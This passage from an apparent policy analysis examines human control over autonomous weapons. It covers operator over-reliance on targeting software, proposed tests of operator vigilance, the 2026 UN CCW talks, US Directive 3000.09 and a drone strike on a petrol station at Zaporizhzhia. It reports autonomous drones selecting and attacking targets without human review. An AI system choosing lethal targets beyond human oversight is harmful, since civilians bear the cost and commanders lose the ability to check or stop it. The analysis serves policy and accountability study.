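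One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts concentrated on the operators' mistakes, but a light on the control panel had led the operators to think that a valve was closed when it was stuck open. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve.

Weapons have failed in a similar way. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three friendly airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures in which an automated aid made an error and the established practice was to rely on the automatic settings. A crew member who trusted the system was acting roughly as the organisation had taught.

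The official US view that responsibility always stays with commanders and operators is meant to prevent anyone from blaming the machine. But if the army gives operators responsibility without the means to exercise it, they become a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they could not prevent. Longo warns that operators may keep formal responsibility while losing any practical chance to interrupt or dissent, for instance when a legal duty of oversight is reduced to confirming one more prompt on a dashboard.

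None of this excuses an operator who had the time and evidence to check and didn't. To divide the blame fairly, investigators should find out who set the pace of review. A commander who gives one officer 500 proposals to review in an eight-hour shift allows less than a minute for each, and deserves more of the blame for a wrong approval than the officer.

### When approval is a decision

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition applies to people as well as software. An approval is a decision only if the operator would probably have refused if the target had been wrong. An operator who would have approved either way is like the program that looked for snow, and their approval is correct only when the machine has chosen the right target.

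An army could measure how well operators catch mistakes by planting known ones in the proposals they review, with a safeguard to stop any real attack. Airport security systems do something similar when they project pictures of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether the staff notice. If a crew approves 45 of 50 planted mistakes, its approval is not control, even if the manual defines it that way. The number of refusals alone would not show this, because a crew that never refuses may be careless or may have excellent software.

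Operators need enough time to carry out the check that would catch the likely mistakes, so no fixed limit would suit every case. It might take ten seconds to confirm that a missile is heading for a ship and ten minutes to find out who lives in a house. If the operator hasn't responded when the time runs out, the system should treat that as a refusal.

**Information.** The operator needs evidence that does not come from the software that proposed the target. The Cove suggests that legal officers ask whether the target is lawful on the evidence they hold "independent of the AI". The operator should also see how old the evidence is and how often the software errs in similar places. A confidence score of 0.94 is a poor substitute for that error rate, because it may not mean that 94% of such targets are correct.

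The Cove also suggests requiring a second person to approve riskier strikes. A second person helps much less if both look at the same screen. Suppose each reviewer catches half the mistakes. If they work from separate evidence, together they will miss about a quarter, but if the same misleading picture fools both, they may still miss nearly half.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, which reduced over-reliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. This precaution is easy to take, but their own volunteers committed to an answer, with no time limit, before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it. Forming an opinion first is unlikely to be enough unless the operator also has evidence to support it.

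**Power to refuse.** An operator who doubts a target should be able to reject it without proving the machine wrong. If approving takes one click but refusing takes a written explanation to a colonel, tired people will approve. A daily quota of targets also pushes them to approve. The Cove's article ends by reminding officers that they can say no, but this means little if those who refuse lose their posts.

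Sometimes these conditions are impossible to meet. A crew defending a ship may have only seconds to act, and a commander with 90 seconds may have no way to check an ally's software. A military can still act lawfully in some of these cases by making the difficult judgement beforehand, as commanders do when they decide where a ship's gun may fire by itself. But it should then treat the attack as delegated to a machine, with the testing and strict limits this requires, rather than as a human decision because an operator clicked to approve it at the last second.

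## The rules governments have adopted and refused

The law of war covers autonomous weapons, as it covers rifles, but no international rule deals specifically with them, for example by requiring armies to test or limit them. Since 2014, governments have discussed whether to write one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that already restricts booby traps, blinding lasers and some other arms.

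People who worry that machines will choose whom to kill generally propose limits on what a machine may select, such as a ban on selecting human beings. Those who worry more about the people using the weapons propose duties for them, such as testing the weapon, checking that it is lawful and keeping records. Governments have found it much easier to agree on general duties than on limits. None of the proposals at the CCW would cover remotely operated weapons.

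### The two-tier proposal

Most proposals for a treaty have two tiers. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the expert talks, the Swiss delegate described this as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others". A ban on every autonomous weapon would remove the guns that protect ships from missiles, even though few people object to those guns, while regulation alone would leave states free to build weapons that nobody could use lawfully.

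States disagree about what belongs in the top tier. On the narrowest version, they would ban only weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, for instance because people cannot anticipate and limit their effects. Existing law already forbids attacks with such weapons, so this ban would add little. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks for two further limits:

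- Nobody may develop or use an autonomous weapon that targets people.
- Autonomous weapons may attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars.

The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon that targets people would not put civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

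The other limit would exclude objects that are lawful targets only because of how the enemy is using them. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon reaches it, whereas a tank remains a military vehicle. This is a good reason for the limit, but the limit would also prevent a defending army from sending autonomous weapons after an invader's ammunition if the invader carried it in civilian lorries. The army could still attack the lorries with weapons that a person aims.

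### What the expert group agreed in September

A group of government experts spent three years on the subject, with 30 days of formal meetings, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, or strictly in the early hours of the next day, since the chair had stopped the clock. The report sets out "elements of an instrument" and binds nobody. In United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting a week later, In den Bosch listed the main elements:

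- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon
- a statement that the law of war applies, with related prohibitions and regulations
- a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, so that people can understand its use and likely effects
- measures on responsibility and accountability

The GGE on LAWS's description may prove the most useful of these. An earlier draft, *Rolling text* (2025), covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Before the group adopted the final version, In den Bosch read out an understanding that the wording refers to what a weapon can do rather than what it was designed to do, which resolves a difficulty with the US definitions. A drone that can run a whole mission alone therefore counts as autonomous even if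 its owner always requires an operator to approve the attack. As under the US directive, attackers have selected a group of targets only if they picked out that particular group, not just a class of object.

Much was cut from the rest of the text on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, summarising the Washington Post's findings, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it behind closed doors. They removed requirements that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack and that the weapons work predictably and reliably. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) adds that the final version leaves out the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, and the need to explain and trace what a weapon did. It also refers only to the law of war, whereas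 the draft covered all international law. The report would therefore not cover a government's use of autonomous weapons against protesters in peacetime, although this would break human rights law.

The requirement of control and human judgement remains, but states interpret it very differently. Türkiye put on record that the requirement creates no new legal standard and does not mean constant direct control. Russia considers human control important but wants each state to decide its form. A requirement that each state can interpret for itself rules out very little. Still, the US, Russia, China and India now accept one description of these weapons, which is an achievement. The American delegate said that agreement on this had "long eluded us".

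### What the review conference decided in November

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years. In 2021 they sent the subject back to the experts, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported. In November 2026 they had to decide what to do with the experts' text.

Shortly before the conference, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly for negotiations on rules. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that five voted against (the US, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea) and nine abstained, including China. The vote could not bind the conference, where Russia held up the agenda on the first day by objecting to observers taking part.

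The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Its president, Julien Thoni, said the 128 members had agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports Thoni as saying that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", which roughly means "develop". An "instrument" can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. States must also develop it by consensus, so the process could end in 2028 with a binding ban, voluntary guidelines or no agreement.

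Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Both descriptions seem fair, since states now have a deadline and a text to start from, which they lacked after the 2021 conference, but those that wanted a treaty were not promised one.

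### The case for and against a treaty

The United States argues that existing law is enough. In a working paper of 4 November, it proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument. It argued that states can adopt non-binding rules, and update them as technology changes, faster than they can a treaty. It also argued that a treaty would create separate legal regimes, because it would bind only the states that ratified it. It said that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians.

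The point about speed is a good one for technical standards, which may go out of date within months, but it is much weaker for a rule like "do not target people", which does not depend on how the software works. The complaint about separate regimes is odd, because the American alternative would bind no state. If some autonomous weapons do protect civilians better, that is a reason to permit those weapons but not to leave the others without binding limits.

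Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that these weapons had big advantages for complying with the law of war. Campaigners suspect it also wants to avoid scrutiny of its weapons in Ukraine. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* reports that diplomats told the Guardian Russia had stalled deliberately while the Americans looked for wording everyone could accept. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Israel, the US and Russia all regarded the demands for a treaty as premature and excessive.

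China's position is less clear. It abstained in the General Assembly, and in September it supported developing rules by consensus within the CCW. The Guardian counts it among the states that expressed support or readiness for a new protocol. A French researcher quoted by the Straits Times called its position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China gives up little by supporting a treaty as long as Russia and the US are blocking one.

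Reports also conflict about France and Germany. The Guardian lists them, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, as opposing a binding law. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, citing NPR, lists them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating one. Both had signed UNODA's *Working paper submitted by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland* (2025), which listed states ready to negotiate. France told the September meeting that the new mandate could be for negotiations, but that France would work towards any mandate everyone could agree on. The most likely explanation is that France would accept a treaty but not insist on one.

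Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama did push for one, and wanted states to agree on it within a year. Austria argued that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way, and that another round of discussion would not settle the questions experts had left open. The disagreement over what "control" means suggests that Austria is right on both points. In den Bosch told Reuters of another argument, that the law of war leaves accountability gaps because it places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines (ThePrint). This argument is less convincing, because duties belong on people. The real gaps concern which people are accountable and how careless they must have been to be held accountable.

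Campaigners share the Red Cross's aims but stress urgency more. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate before armies come to depend on these weapons. That worry is reasonable, because getting an army to give up a weapon is much harder than stopping it from buying one.

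### Consensus and the landmine treaty

By September, 76 states, including 70 of the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), had said they were ready to negotiate. They still could not get a mandate, because the CCW decides by consensus, which lets any member block a decision.

This rule favours states that want no new law. If the talks fail, those states get the outcome they prefer. A state that wants a strong treaty can also block a weak text, but then it gets nothing. Texts therefore drift towards whatever the least willing government will accept, as happened on the last day of the expert talks. According to the Guardian, the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in the past 30 years. (It did adopt a protocol in 2003 on clearing up unexploded munitions.)

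Supporters of consensus argue that it keeps the countries that build the weapons in the talks. South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because separate forums might deepen the divisions between states.

Landmines are the main precedent for negotiating a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. CIVICUS Lens's *Killer robots* notes that states then banned anti-personnel mines in a separate agreement, the Ottawa Treaty. Canada had invited willing governments to write the treaty, and they signed it about 14 months later, in December 1997. No country could veto the text. States banned cluster munitions in a similar way in 2008.

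More than 160 countries joined the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, but the US, Russia and China never did. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left it because they fear a Russian attack. The treaty seems to have worked well mainly among states that did not expect to need mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons could have the same weakness, and compliance would be harder to check. An inspector can recognise a mine, but an autonomous drone may differ from a piloted one only in its software.

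States could also negotiate new rules inside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that under Article 8 of the Convention, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and if 65 members agree, the UN must convene a conference to negotiate it. The 70 members that say they are ready to negotiate would be enough, but it is less certain that all of them would vote to bypass Russia and the US. Opponents could still demand that the conference adopt any text by consensus.

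### What the US directive requires

For now, the rules with the most practical effect are the ones that armies set for themselves. The best known is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which mainly imposes duties on people. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise the "appropriate levels of human judgment" discussed earlier, and the armed services must certify that operators are trained to do so. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt to it, and lawyers must review it.

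The senior review mentioned earlier has two stages, and three officials, drawn from four offices in all, must approve the weapon at each stage. A weapon must go through the review again if the Pentagon substantially changes its algorithms, intended targets or setting, so that it falls outside what the officials approved. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

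The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects. Defensive systems that select people as targets are not exempt, so the directive requires more scrutiny for attacks on people but does not forbid them.

Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. But no clause requires a person to approve each strike. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That claim is hard to reconcile with the directive, which explains how to get fully autonomous weapons approved.

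The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which seems to leave out software that only proposes targets. CSIS argues that the definition should cover any software that can select targets and direct weapons at them without further human intervention. That would close a loophole, because an army could otherwise use simple drones and put all the autonomy in the program that controls them. The broader definition would still exclude software that proposes targets for a person to approve, even if that person only glances at them.

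### The order to rewrite it and the Senate's clause

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary, citing the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asking how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians (Gallego 2026). Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He is probably right that the military wants them, but a reliable weapon can still hit the wrong kind of target.

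The Pentagon had not released a new text by late September and appears not to have released one by early December, three months after the deadline. The 2023 version therefore seems to remain in force.

Congress could write some of these requirements into law, so that the Pentagon could not drop them alone. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. Weapons would have to allow commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", which the bill defines in more detail than the directive does. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses.

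These requirements are useful, but they would rely on the Pentagon's testing office, whose proposed budget for the year is two-thirds lower. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. The House committee's version is much vaguer and tells the Pentagon to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind. The Senate bill had not reached the floor when NOTUS reported on it in June, and the clause does not appear to have become law by early December.

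### Testing the rules on Zaporizhzhia

The drone used in the strike on Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, its target list apparently included propane tanks, and nobody had selected the three victims. The table applies each rule to those facts as if the rule had bound the people who sent the drone.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Would it have forbidden the strike? | Would it help identify who must answer? |
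|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ban on attacking civilian objects | Binding on Russia | Yes, unless the station was a lawful target | Yes, those who knowingly ordered or launched the attack |
| Experts' report | Not binding | Probably only if existing law did | Only in general terms |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Not agreed | Probably not, because the listed targets were objects | No |
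| Limit to objects that are military by nature | Dropped from the draft | Yes | Yes, whoever listed the tanks or sent the drone |
| Human review of targets chosen by AI | Cut from the report | Yes, because the drone could not show anyone its target | Yes, the reviewer, or whoever launched it without one |
| Directive 3000.09 | In force for the US only | Not by itself, but the weapon would have needed senior approval | Those who approved the weapon, though not necessarily the strike |
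| Senate clause | Not law | Probably, because nobody could supervise the drone or take control | Partly, through its records |

The campaigners' most prominent demand is a ban on weapons that target people. It would probably not have covered this strike, since it leaves out people who die because they are near an object the machine selected. The ban would still be useful, because it would cover the ten Ukrainian drones that reportedly attacked everything they saw.

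The limit restricting targets to objects that are military by nature fits the case best. Under existing law, a prosecutor has to find out whether Ukrainian soldiers were refuelling at the station and what the attackers knew about it. Under this limit, neither question would matter, because a commercial petrol station is never military by nature. The target list on the drone's computer and the route to the station would be enough to show a breach, although a prosecutor would still have to find out who was responsible.

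Russia has not accepted that limit. It can block the limit at the CCW and stay out of any treaty that other states write elsewhere. The limit also would not have applied if Russia had fitted an antenna and a pilot had picked out the same tanks on a screen. The existing ban on attacking civilian objects, which already binds Russia, would have covered that strike too.
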